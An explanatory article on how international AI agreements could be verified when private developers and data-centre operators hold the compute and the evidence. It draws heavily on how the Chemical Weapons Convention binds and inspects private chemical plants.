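# Verifying international AI commitments when companies and subnational governments hold the capability

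## Who holds AI capability, and what would a treaty have to verify?

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on missiles because each could count the other's, at first by satellite and later with inspectors on the ground. Several governments and companies now want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), which would also need verification. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an opinion article of September 2026, argues that a slowdown has to be collective because a country or company that slows down alone hands an advantage to its rivals, and that signatories who cannot check on one another have reason to assume the worst and cheat.

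National governments sign treaties, but companies own the most capable AI models and most of the chips that train them. Provinces and US states also have a say over some of the rules and some of the buildings that house the chips. Missiles mostly did not pose this difficulty. A "capability holder" is anyone who controls the chips, models or know-how that an agreement restricts, whether a company, a university or a government.

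### Compute, training runs and weights

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. A model starts as a very large set of more or less random numbers. During a training run, chips process text, images or other data in batches, adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

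The size of a training run follows from simple arithmetic:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running × share of top speed achieved

Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. A developer that ran 30,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of top speed would perform about 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

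An inspector could see only part of that sum from outside. Chips fill large buildings and draw a lot of power, so their number is hard to hide. The operator's own logs are the main record of how long the chips worked on one job and what the job was. Half as many chips running for twice as long give the same total, and a hall of chips used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to train a new model. The Lowy Institute points to early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish training from other computation, but nobody has yet run such experiments at scale in working facilities.

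A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, so someone can take the model off a site without moving any chips.

### The capability holders

Several kinds of organisation hold a piece of what an inspector would need.

| Capability holder | What it controls | What only it can show an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek | Model weights, training methods, the decision to train or release | The size and purpose of a training run, full test results, models in internal use |
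| Cloud and data-centre operators, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Buildings, power supply, installed chips, customer accounts | Which customer used which chips, and for how long |
| Chip designers and makers, such as Nvidia, Huawei and TSMC | Chip designs and the supply of new chips | How many chips left the factory, their serial numbers, the first buyers |
| Universities and research centres | Smaller clusters, researchers' know-how | Their own experiments and who worked on them |
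| Provincial, state and city governments | Some computing centres, and permits for land and buildings | Records of the centres they own, permit files |

A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, holds the evidence that outsiders find hardest to reconstruct. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, describes Anthropic's advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives, who would design tests of what the company's model, Claude, can do in those fields and run the response when users' queries about these subjects escalate. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post. Sofi compares the work to that of a verification officer at an international body, except that people in these company posts answer to a chief executive and a board. It is unclear whether anyone outside the companies will ever see their results.

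Some companies fill several of these roles. Google designs chips, runs data centres and trains models, but OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their compute from cloud companies, so two firms keep records of the same training run. This makes it harder to assign responsibility, but an inspector can compare the two sets of records.

The holders of one training run are not necessarily all in one country, either. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The move addresses Chinese customers using American-designed chips in a third country. A country can also host many data centres without developing a frontier model. Australia has none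 of its own, but the Lowy Institute counts 160 data centres there and 90 more in development.

Chip supply is the most concentrated part of AI production. Outside China, Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them, so the two firms' records cover a large part of the world's stock. Export licences already give governments some of this information. But the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. If he is right about the orders, Nvidia's records will cover a shrinking share of the chips in China, even if China is many years behind, as he thinks. An agreement would then need the same records from Chinese chipmakers.

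Universities own far less compute than the large companies, and they matter more for the people they train and the methods they publish than for their hardware. Some of their machines depend on subnational money. New York State, for example, helps pay for Empire AI, a computing centre shared by a group of universities in the state. In China, provincial and city governments have backed computing centres of their own. Subnational governments also make law, and California and New York have passed acts on frontier developers.

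### States sign, companies hold the evidence

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an example of the older arrangement. The American and Soviet governments owned every missile it banned, and their own officers kept the records. When Soviet inspectors visited an American base, the government that had signed the treaty hosted them. Soviet inspectors also monitored the gates of a plant in Utah owned by a private firm, Hercules, which had made rocket motors for one of the banned missiles. But Hercules had made those motors for the US Army, which was part of the government that had signed.

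An AI developer has many customers and several close rivals, and an inspector would want to examine its most valuable property. Its government may know little more about a training run in progress than a foreign government does. A foreign state would therefore rely on two reports, the company's to its government and that government's to the other parties, and either could be wrong.

A company's home government can make it switch off a product around the world. Answering questions from parliament, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed that users lost access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a US export-control decision in June 2026, and that Europeans had no say in it. This power applies to public products, but to find out what a company is training or testing internally, a government needs either the company's cooperation or a law that compels disclosure.

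International bodies have even less power over AI companies. Sofi gives the example of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. The OPCW wants AI companies to engage with it because AI tools could make it easier to design toxic chemicals, but it cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its tests for review or to consult anyone before releasing a model.

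### Three kinds of commitment

What an inspector would need from these holders depends on what the states have promised, and current proposals contain three rather different promises.

The most direct commitment is a limit on training runs, such as the Lowy Institute's example of a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a new model. To check compliance, an inspector has to establish the total compute for each run, which depends on logs kept by the developer and the data-centre operator. It is harder to show that no run above the cap took place anywhere else. Even accurate figures from every declared data centre would not prove this, because a developer could split a run between sites or use an undeclared one.

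States might agree to limit physical objects, by capping how many advanced chips a country may hold or requiring large clusters to stay at known addresses. Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and compare both with the makers' sales records, so verifying this kind of promise comes closest to counting missiles. But inspectors learn little from a count about how the chips are used. The same chips can train a dangerous model, run a hospital's image analysis or forecast the weather, and a cap low enough to prevent the dangerous training would also obstruct the other uses.

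Duties to test and safeguard models govern the developer's conduct. A company might have to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, let outside evaluators in, protect the weights against theft and keep the means to shut the model down. The developer holds almost all the evidence of compliance. An inspector has to judge whether the tests were good, whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether the company runs a stronger, untested model internally. Each new version needs a new check. Of the three promises, this is the hardest to verify from a distance and the one that governments and companies have so far been most willing to put in writing.

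### Diplomacy in December 2026

No binding international agreement on AI provides for inspections. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding but relies on reports from its own parties. In the autumn of 2026, governments added a series of political statements.

Of these, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, goes furthest on verification. Its signatories want mandatory testing before release, by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The first list of signatories had leaders or ministers from 20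 countries and the President of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. They included Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India, so the governments with authority over most of the leading developers had not signed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he hoped to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

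On 23 September, company executives and the scientist Yoshua Bengio briefed a high-level UN Security Council meeting on AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

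*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report in Chinese (Shang and Tan, 2026), describes governments' differing positions on AI at the UN Security Council. France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN and strengthen safeguards. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on controls at national level, and that any dialogue should be between governments. If Russia's position prevailed, companies would be left out of talks about their own records.

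After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a line of communication for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the text. The main difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions limits or checks.

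When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports him saying that they had not discussed the definition. He spoke against strong regulation of AI the same day. According to Bessent, the presidents also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. That promise concerns the conduct of their own armed forces, so the problem of private evidence hardly applies. AsiaOne expects them to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

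Companies have themselves signed one of these texts, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories on 9 November were nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration describes quick results on verification as urgent. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting the models down, even during training. But they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration sets up no inspectorate and no penalty. Google, Meta, the Chinese developers, and the governments of the United States and China are not among the signatories.

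There are no AI inspections to study, so the best evidence comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. The CWC bans chemical weapons and also monitors the civilian chemical industry, using inspectors employed by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Nuclear inspectors also enter some privately owned power stations, but reactors are few and governments license each one. The chemical industry is large, competitive and mostly private, and some substances used in pesticides, plastics or inks can also be used in weapons. Chemical firms have trade secrets to protect and never signed the convention, yet international inspectors have been visiting their plants for more than 25 years.

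## How does a treaty between states come to bind a private company?

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds chemical companies only through the law of the country where they operate, and it requires every member state to have such a law. A national statute implements the treaty, regulations spell out what a firm must do, and firms that don't comply face a penalty. A state that leaves out one of these steps has made a promise to other governments that it cannot make its companies keep. The United States was in that position for more than two and a half years.

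### The duties in Articles VI and VII

Article VII of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, as published by the OPCW, requires each state party to forbid people and companies ("natural and legal persons") on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to the state itself, and to make violations a crime. States parties may not make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, so they must bar their companies from doing so too. Their criminal law must also cover what their nationals do abroad, but this duty applies only to people, so the convention leaves a company's foreign subsidiary to the law of the country where it operates.

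Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers legitimate chemical activity at plants that handle chemicals on the convention's three lists, called Schedules, and at some other plants. Each state party must send the OPCW a declaration, a formal report of the relevant sites and activities, within 30 days of the convention's entry into force for that state. It must then send declarations every year and give inspectors access. These duties all fall on the state, although private firms often own the plants and hold the information.

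Every state party must also name a National Authority, an office that acts as its contact point with the OPCW and other members. The convention does not specify which ministry the office belongs in or what powers it should have over industry. In some countries a treaty becomes domestic law automatically, while others generally need an act of parliament (Tanzman and Kellman, *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration*, Beijing seminar paper, 2000). Even countries where treaties take effect automatically need further rules, because the convention contains no prison terms or reporting forms.

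Many governments were slow to write laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. By May 2000, only 47 of 135 states parties had notified the OPCW of their implementing laws, according to Kelle (2000) in *The CWC at Three*. Kelle doubted that the others had made chemical weapons a crime at home.

### The American chain, step by step

The US Senate consented to ratification on 24 April 1997, five days before the convention came into force. It voted 74 to 26 and attached 28 conditions (Clinton, 1997). The remaining steps took three years.

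| Date | Step | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 1997 | The United States ratifies the convention | None yet |
| 21 October 1998 | The Implementation Act becomes law | The government gains the power to demand reports, seek warrants and punish refusals, but has not yet written the rules |
| 25 June 1999 | President Clinton signs Executive Order 13128 | The Commerce Department receives the task of regulating industry |
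| 30 December 1999 | The Commerce Department publishes its regulations | Firms have until 30 March 2000 to send their first declarations |
| May 2000 | OPCW inspectors complete their first American industry inspection | Companies begin to receive inspectors |

Part of this delay was accidental. Both chambers had passed an earlier implementing bill, but the House attached a rider just before a recess and the Senate never voted on it, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology. Congress then passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* as part of a large spending law.

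The Act makes the State Department the National Authority, but companies send their declarations to the Commerce Department, and the State Department forwards them to the OPCW. Other countries divide the work in similar ways. Tanzman and Kellman point out that a National Authority may have little experience with private industry, while a ministry of commerce deals with it every day.

Anyone in the United States who produces, processes, consumes, imports or exports a chemical covered by the convention must keep records and file reports. Congress set a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each failure to do so. Refusing entry or obstructing an authorised inspection can bring a penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation. Anyone who knowingly commits either kind of violation can also be imprisoned for up to a year. Making or possessing a chemical weapon is punishable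 by any term of years in prison, or by life imprisonment or death if someone dies as a result.

The Act defines a "person" to include companies, institutions and US states, although the Supreme Court narrowed the criminal ban in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Congress also amended the bankruptcy code so that a firm's insolvency does not suspend enforcement.

### What the delay cost

The American industry declaration was due at the end of May 1997, but the Commerce Department had no rules for collecting the figures until the regulations came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's office in charge, dates the first submissions to March 2000.

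The missing American declarations shifted inspections to companies in other countries. European governments complained that their countries had received close to 60 per cent of all industry inspections in 1998 (Levy 1999, *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*). The OPCW had planned visits to American plants for 1999 and moved some elsewhere when it became clear that the declarations would not arrive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* reports that this caused resentment. Some members insisted that inspectors visit the United States before returning to plants elsewhere, so inspectors who could have handled two or three industry missions a week had little to do in the second half of 1999. By 1 May 2000 the OPCW had completed or begun 237 industry inspections, none of them at an American commercial plant.

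Levy blames a bureaucratic logjam rather than resistance from the chemical industry, which had supported the treaty. She also argues that the United States could no longer credibly criticise other members' violations while it was in violation itself. Friction continued after the regulations came out. The Commerce Department planned to host only one OPCW team at a time and to leave at least a week between inspections, citing limited money and staff and the need to protect trade secrets. But the system did start to work. In a 2002 speech, Goldman, a Commerce Department official, said that his office handled more than 700 declarations a year and had hosted 35 inspections since May 2000.

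### Foreign inspectors and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a firm whose owner objected. The Court allowed officials to get an administrative warrant for such inspections without evidence that the firm had broken the law, as long as they showed that they had chosen the firm under a reasonable general plan.

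Routine OPCW inspections, which are scheduled or randomly selected and involve no accusation, fit this model fairly well. Under the 1998 Act, the government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can apply to a judge for an administrative warrant, normally without the company present. Its affidavit must show, among other things, that the site has to report under the Act, that the OPCW selected it by the convention's own procedure and, for most kinds of site, that it has not had more than one routine inspection that year. If it does, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. An owner can gain some time by refusing consent, but wilfully refusing entry to inspectors who hold a warrant is an offence.

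Challenge inspections are harder to fit into American law. In these, one state party suspects another of a breach and requests a short-notice visit to a particular site. If the site's owner refuses, the US government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring. The evidence comes from the requesting state, which may have only a suspicion, or intelligence it does not want to show to a foreign court, so the judge could turn the application down. The convention's drafters anticipated some of this. A state must allow as much access as it can during a challenge inspection, but it may take into account its constitutional obligations on searches and property.

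Congress added other protections for companies. The government may not make anyone waive a constitutional right under the Act in return for a federal contract or benefit, so it cannot use its purchasing to obtain consent in advance. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not. The Act gives no reason for excluding them, but the exclusion lets a firm admit the OPCW without also admitting the regulators it deals with for other purposes.

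A company that loses a trade secret through an inspection can sue its own government for taking its property, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity. The company must give a year's notice, during which the National Authority seeks redress by diplomatic and other means. In court, the company must first present enough evidence to support its claim on its face, and the government must then disprove it. The court considers, among other things, the value of the information and whether the same technology has emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time of the inspection.

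If the government loses, it has to try to recover the money. Congress prescribed sanctions of at least ten years against an inspector whose actions made the United States liable, and of at least five years against a foreign government that knowingly helped the inspector disclose the secret. The president can waive the sanctions on governments. This arrangement makes it easier for a company to accept inspectors whom it did not choose and cannot easily sue. Promising to compensate AI companies would be much more expensive, because leaked model weights might be worth billions of dollars and a court would have to put a price on them.

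### The American exceptions

Two provisions of the Act limit inspectors, whatever the convention requires. No sample they collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. The president may also refuse an inspection of any facility if he concludes that it could endanger national security. Debate over this power has been about challenge inspections, but the wording is broad enough to cover routine ones. The Act does not require the president to give reasons, and it provides no review of the decision.

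Levy argues that the refusal power contradicts the convention, under which members must accept challenge inspections anywhere on their territory and without delay. The sample rule, in her view, severely weakens the inspectors' right to have material analysed at certified laboratories off the site. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reports that supporters of the treaty also feared it would lose effectiveness if other countries adopted similar provisions. The supporters had hoped to revise the bill in a conference between the two chambers, but it went into the spending law unamended, without a conference.

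Defenders of the provisions reply that they protect national security and companies' proprietary information. This is a fair defence of the sample rule. A sample can reveal how a firm makes its product, and a certified laboratory inside the United States can still analyse it, although other governments then have to trust results produced in the inspected country. The defence is weaker for the refusal power, because the convention already contains safeguards against abuse. Three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can vote to stop a challenge inspection, and the inspected state can shield sensitive items during the visit. The president's power goes further and lets the suspected party decide whether an inspection takes place.

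In a third departure, which received less attention, Congress exempted mixtures containing less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical, the category with the widest civilian use, from routine inspection and reporting. In May 2000 the OPCW's members agreed on a limit of 30 per cent for Schedule 3 chemicals and some Schedule 2 chemicals. The new limit would not apply until January 2002, a delay Kelle attributes to the need to correct the American statute. An AI law that set a fixed FLOP threshold could cause the same problem, probably sooner, because training methods change faster than industrial chemistry.

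### Britain and Australia

Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 allows the government to request information from companies. Tanzman and Kellman list it among the laws that punish a firm for withholding information only if the firm does so intentionally or recklessly and without a reasonable excuse. The penalty is a fine. A director who consents to a company's offence, or whose neglect leads to it, is also guilty. A minister can authorise OPCW inspectors to enter a site without a judge's approval.

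Australia's Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994 requires a facility that works with scheduled chemicals to have a permit. Its operator must report in the form and at the intervals that the regulations set. Failure to report is punishable by up to a year in prison. A company is also responsible for what its directors, employees and agents do on its behalf unless it can show that it took reasonable precautions.

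Tanzman and Kellman concede that permits can be bureaucratic and even onerous, but they see an advantage in permits identifying who has to report. A government that relies on requests instead must first find the firms. This would matter for AI because a company can rent chips in someone else's building without owning a recognisable plant.

### A draft AI treaty that relies on the chemical precedent

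In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a full draft treaty with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require international approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

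Much like the CWC, the draft places these duties on states. Each party agrees not to conduct a prohibited run and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. Each must also create or empower a domestic agency that stays in contact with AI researchers and penalises restricted research. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 Implementation Act and the Commerce Department regulations as evidence that a state can restrict its own private sector to keep a treaty promise. They also cite Congress's amendment of the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

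The chemical law supports that general claim, but implementing it was slow. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days from entry into force to locate, register and consolidate all their large clusters. The United States took 32 months just to publish its chemical regulations, even though industry cooperated and the country had helped design the treaty. To meet that 120-day deadline, a party to an AI agreement would need to pass its statute and draft its regulations before the agreement came into force.

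The draft also requires far more access than the 1998 Act provides. It calls for continuous verification at declared clusters, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present to approve each run above the lower threshold. A warrant for a chemical plant covers a single inspection with start and end dates. Scher and colleagues have a closer precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the US government, and the plants cannot operate without a federal licence. The Supreme Court has allowed officials to search a few heavily regulated kinds of business without a warrant, such as mines and gun dealers, but data centres have no comparable history of regulation. Congress would probably have to license large clusters first and make access a condition of the licence, much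 as Australia does. It would then have to depart from its own 1998 rule against making people give up constitutional rights in exchange for federal benefits, and the courts might object.

Owners of smaller clusters would have to move their chips. As a legal basis for this, the draft's commentary cites the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays compensation. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

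### The powers an AI authority would need

Some of the powers that an AI authority would need already exist in laws with other purposes.

| Power over developers and data centres | Counterpart in US chemical law | Existing laws that supply part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid runs or clusters above a limit | Criminal ban on chemical weapons | No US or EU law caps training compute |
| Find the holders of large clusters | Declarations by every covered firm | US export licences record chips that go abroad; EU rules make larger data centres report their energy use |
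| Demand records and advance notice of training runs | Duty to keep records and report | The EU AI Act of 2024 requires notice to the European Commission for models above 10^25 FLOP; California's frontier AI act of 2025 requires safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Admit inspectors, including foreign ones | Consent or warrant, with a federal escort | The Commission can evaluate models itself; the act makes no provision for international inspectors |
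| Stop a run or withdraw a model | Court injunctions | US export controls can cut off foreign users; the Commission can restrict or recall a model on the EU market |
| Punish violations | Fines of up to $5,000 or $25,000, and up to a year in prison | The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; California's act allows up to $1 million per violation |
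| Compensate firms for leaked secrets | Right to sue the US government | General trade-secret and property law |

The EU has the most of these powers, but its AI Act mostly does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services to the public and likewise exclude systems that a company keeps to itself. A treaty that limited training would need to cover development before release. California's law goes a little further, because large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

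The US federal government briefly imposed its own reporting duty on AI companies. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The chemical industry's duties rest on a statute that only Congress can repeal, and other governments would have good reason to ask for a similar statute for AI.

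The fines would have to be much larger than those in the chemical law. A company that kept inspectors out for a year at $25,000 a day would owe about $9 million. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at roughly $500,000, so a cluster of 30,000 of these chips would cost over $900 million. A developer that expected to gain an advantage over its rivals could treat the fine as a minor expense, so the threat of prison for executives or the loss of its operating licence would matter more.

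Cross-border work also requires more than Article VII of the CWC provides. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for the part of restricted research that happens under its jurisdiction, so that nobody can escape the rules by dividing the work among countries. The CWC requires a state to extend its law to its individual citizens abroad, but not to its companies there. If an AI agreement copied that clause, a developer could move its training to a subsidiary in a country outside the agreement and staff it with local citizens. To prevent this, each party would have to extend its law to the foreign subsidiaries that its companies control, or to the chips, as American export controls already do.

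## How are private chemical plants inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention?

With a national law in place, OPCW inspectors can enter a private plant on a few days' notice. By the end of August 2025 they had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. These were all routine visits. The chemicals a plant handles determine how often inspectors come, how long they stay and what they may look at.

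### The three schedules and the OCPFs

The convention's three schedules group chemicals by their value for weapons and their use in industry. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent VX. Few places handle enough of these chemicals to have to declare them. At the end of 2024 the world had 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities, according to the OPCW's annual report (2025). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows that Britain has only one, at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down.

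Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could be used in a weapon but also have legitimate uses in modest quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in some inks and dyes and a precursor (starting material) of mustard gas. Schedule 3 chemicals have much larger markets. Armies used one of them, phosgene, as a poison gas in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make polycarbonate plastic and foam.

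The remaining category, "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), covers plants that make large quantities of unlisted organic chemicals, such as a big aspirin plant. The convention includes them because some have equipment that could be switched to making weapons or precursors. Plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine get particular attention because these elements are found in chemical weapons such as the nerve agent sarin (phosphorus and fluorine) and mustard gas (sulphur).

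By the end of 2024, countries had declared 5,502 facilities, of which 4,617 were "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). The convention exempts smaller operations from routine inspection, which left 5,072 of the 5,502 open to inspectors.

### One Schedule 2 plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a factory in England makes thiodiglycol for ink companies, in quantities large enough for inspection. Under the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published by the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the British government must send the OPCW two declarations about the factory each year. The first is a forecast of how much thiodiglycol the factory will make and when, due at least 60 days before the year begins. The second gives the actual figures and is due within 90 days after the year ends. For activities in 2025, that deadline was 31 March 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

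The company supplies the information to the UK National Authority, an office in the energy department. It includes the owner's name, the address, the building that houses the plant, its production capacity, and how much thiodiglycol the site made, processed, used, imported and exported. The company must also state what the chemical is for and, if possible, what kind of product its customers make with it. It does not have to describe its manufacturing process. If the company plans an extra production run mid-year, the government must tell the OPCW at least five days before the run begins.

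Inspectors first visit a new plant of this kind within a year after it first declares production. They assess the plant's risk by considering how toxic its chemicals are, how much of those chemicals and their raw materials it stocks, how much it can produce, and how easily someone could convert it to make toxic chemicals or fill weapons with them. This assessment affects how often inspectors return.

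The inspectors also prepare a draft facility agreement, which follows a standard model and sets out how inspections at that site will run. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority for officials who escort inspectors, lists some of the contents: which areas inspectors may enter, how they take samples, which records they see and where confidential papers are kept. The OPCW and the British government have 90 days after the first inspection to conclude the agreement, unless they decide that the site does not need one. The company is not a party to the agreement, so it relies on its government to negotiate acceptable terms.

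After that, the OPCW chooses when to come back. It has to weigh the risk and the results of earlier visits, keep the date unpredictable and inspect no more than twice a year. In practice, visits are much rarer. British Schedule 2 sites are inspected every three to four years on average, according to the UK National Authority's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

The OPCW must give the British government at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach the factory. The National Authority telephones the company at once, then confirms in writing the inspectors' names, their arrival time and the focus of the visit. Two to four inspectors normally come, all full-time OPCW staff whom Britain has already accepted. At the airport, British officials check the inspectors' passports and written mandate, and compare their equipment with an approved list. The government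 then has 12 hours to get the team to the site. Two officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down stay with the inspectors throughout.

The company opens the visit with a briefing. The convention limits this to three hours, and one is usually enough. Since the inspectors arrive knowing little about the site, the company explains the site's layout and history, where it makes the declared chemical, what other scheduled chemicals it keeps, and any safety rules or worries about trade secrets. The inspectors may then ask for a tour before they agree on an inspection plan with the company and the officials.

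Inspectors at a Schedule 2 plant check that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals and, above all, that it is not making any. They also check that the quantities of Schedule 2 chemicals it has produced, processed or consumed are consistent with its declaration, and that nobody has diverted those chemicals to a prohibited purpose.

Inspectors walk through the plant to look for signs of Schedule 1 production. They can follow the materials from the raw-material store, along the feed lines and past the outside of the reaction vessels, to the storage tanks and waste treatment. They typically also ask to see control rooms, disused plants, laboratories, warehouses, the medical room and the fire station. The National Authority advises companies to have details of their gas detectors, air filtration and emergency medicines ready. Filtration and medicines can help inspectors detect nerve agent production,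 because a factory that made nerve agents would probably need antidotes in its first-aid room and better filtration than a factory that made an ink ingredient. Inspectors may question staff, but they do not operate equipment.

For the other two aims they turn to the accounts. They draw up a mass balance, which works like a bank statement for a chemical:

opening stock + production + purchases − sales − own use − waste and losses = closing stock

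If the factory began the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, made 120, bought none, sold 90, used 25 in its own products and lost 2 as waste, it should have 8 tonnes left. If its records show only 6, the company has to explain what happened to the other 2. The inspectors make this calculation for the three previous calendar years and for the current year up to the day of the visit, using production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. A company with two days' notice may have time to clean a reaction vessel but hardly enough to forge three years of consistent paperwork. It could still hide a small diversion by recording it as a loss.

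Sampling is a more direct test. The convention provides for it at Schedule 2 plants to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but inspectors seldom do it. When they do, factory staff take the samples while the inspectors watch. Two more inspectors usually join the team for this work. The inspectors bring their own instruments and need about 20 square metres of laboratory space, preferably on the site. As a last resort, and if the National Authority agrees, they can send samples to an OPCW-designated laboratory.

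The inspection may last no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors could insist on working around the clock, but in Britain they try to keep to the site's normal hours. At a factory that operates eight hours a day, that leaves about 32 hours for inspection.

The inspectors have another 24 hours to write their preliminary findings. The company and the officials read the draft, correct mistakes and point out sensitive business information. The inspectors and the National Authority sign the result. Before the team leaves, officials make sure its computer drives are blank and that it takes no documents without the site's consent.

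The OPCW sends the government a final report for comment, within ten days according to the Indian manual. In 2024, 108 of the 200 industry inspections led to a recommendation to add information to a declaration. In British experience, these corrections are usually small. The report is confidential, so other governments mostly have to trust the OPCW's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

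### Notice and intensity in the four categories

The OPCW treats the other categories differently, as this table shows. The inspection, site and inspector-day figures are for 2024. An inspector-day is one inspector's work for one day. The last row gives the average wait if the 2024 rate continued.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 24 hours before arrival in the country | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours before arrival at the site |
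| Time limit | None | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Past years of records checked in Britain | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Facility agreement | Yes | Yes, unless both sides agree to do without | No | No |
| Inspector-days per visit | 21 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Sites open to inspection | 28 | 229 | 374 | 4,441 |
| Inspections | 11 | 42 | 10 | 137 |
| Inspections as a share of open sites | 39% | 18% | 3% | 3% |
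| Average time between visits | 2.5 years | 5.5 years | 37 years | 32 years |

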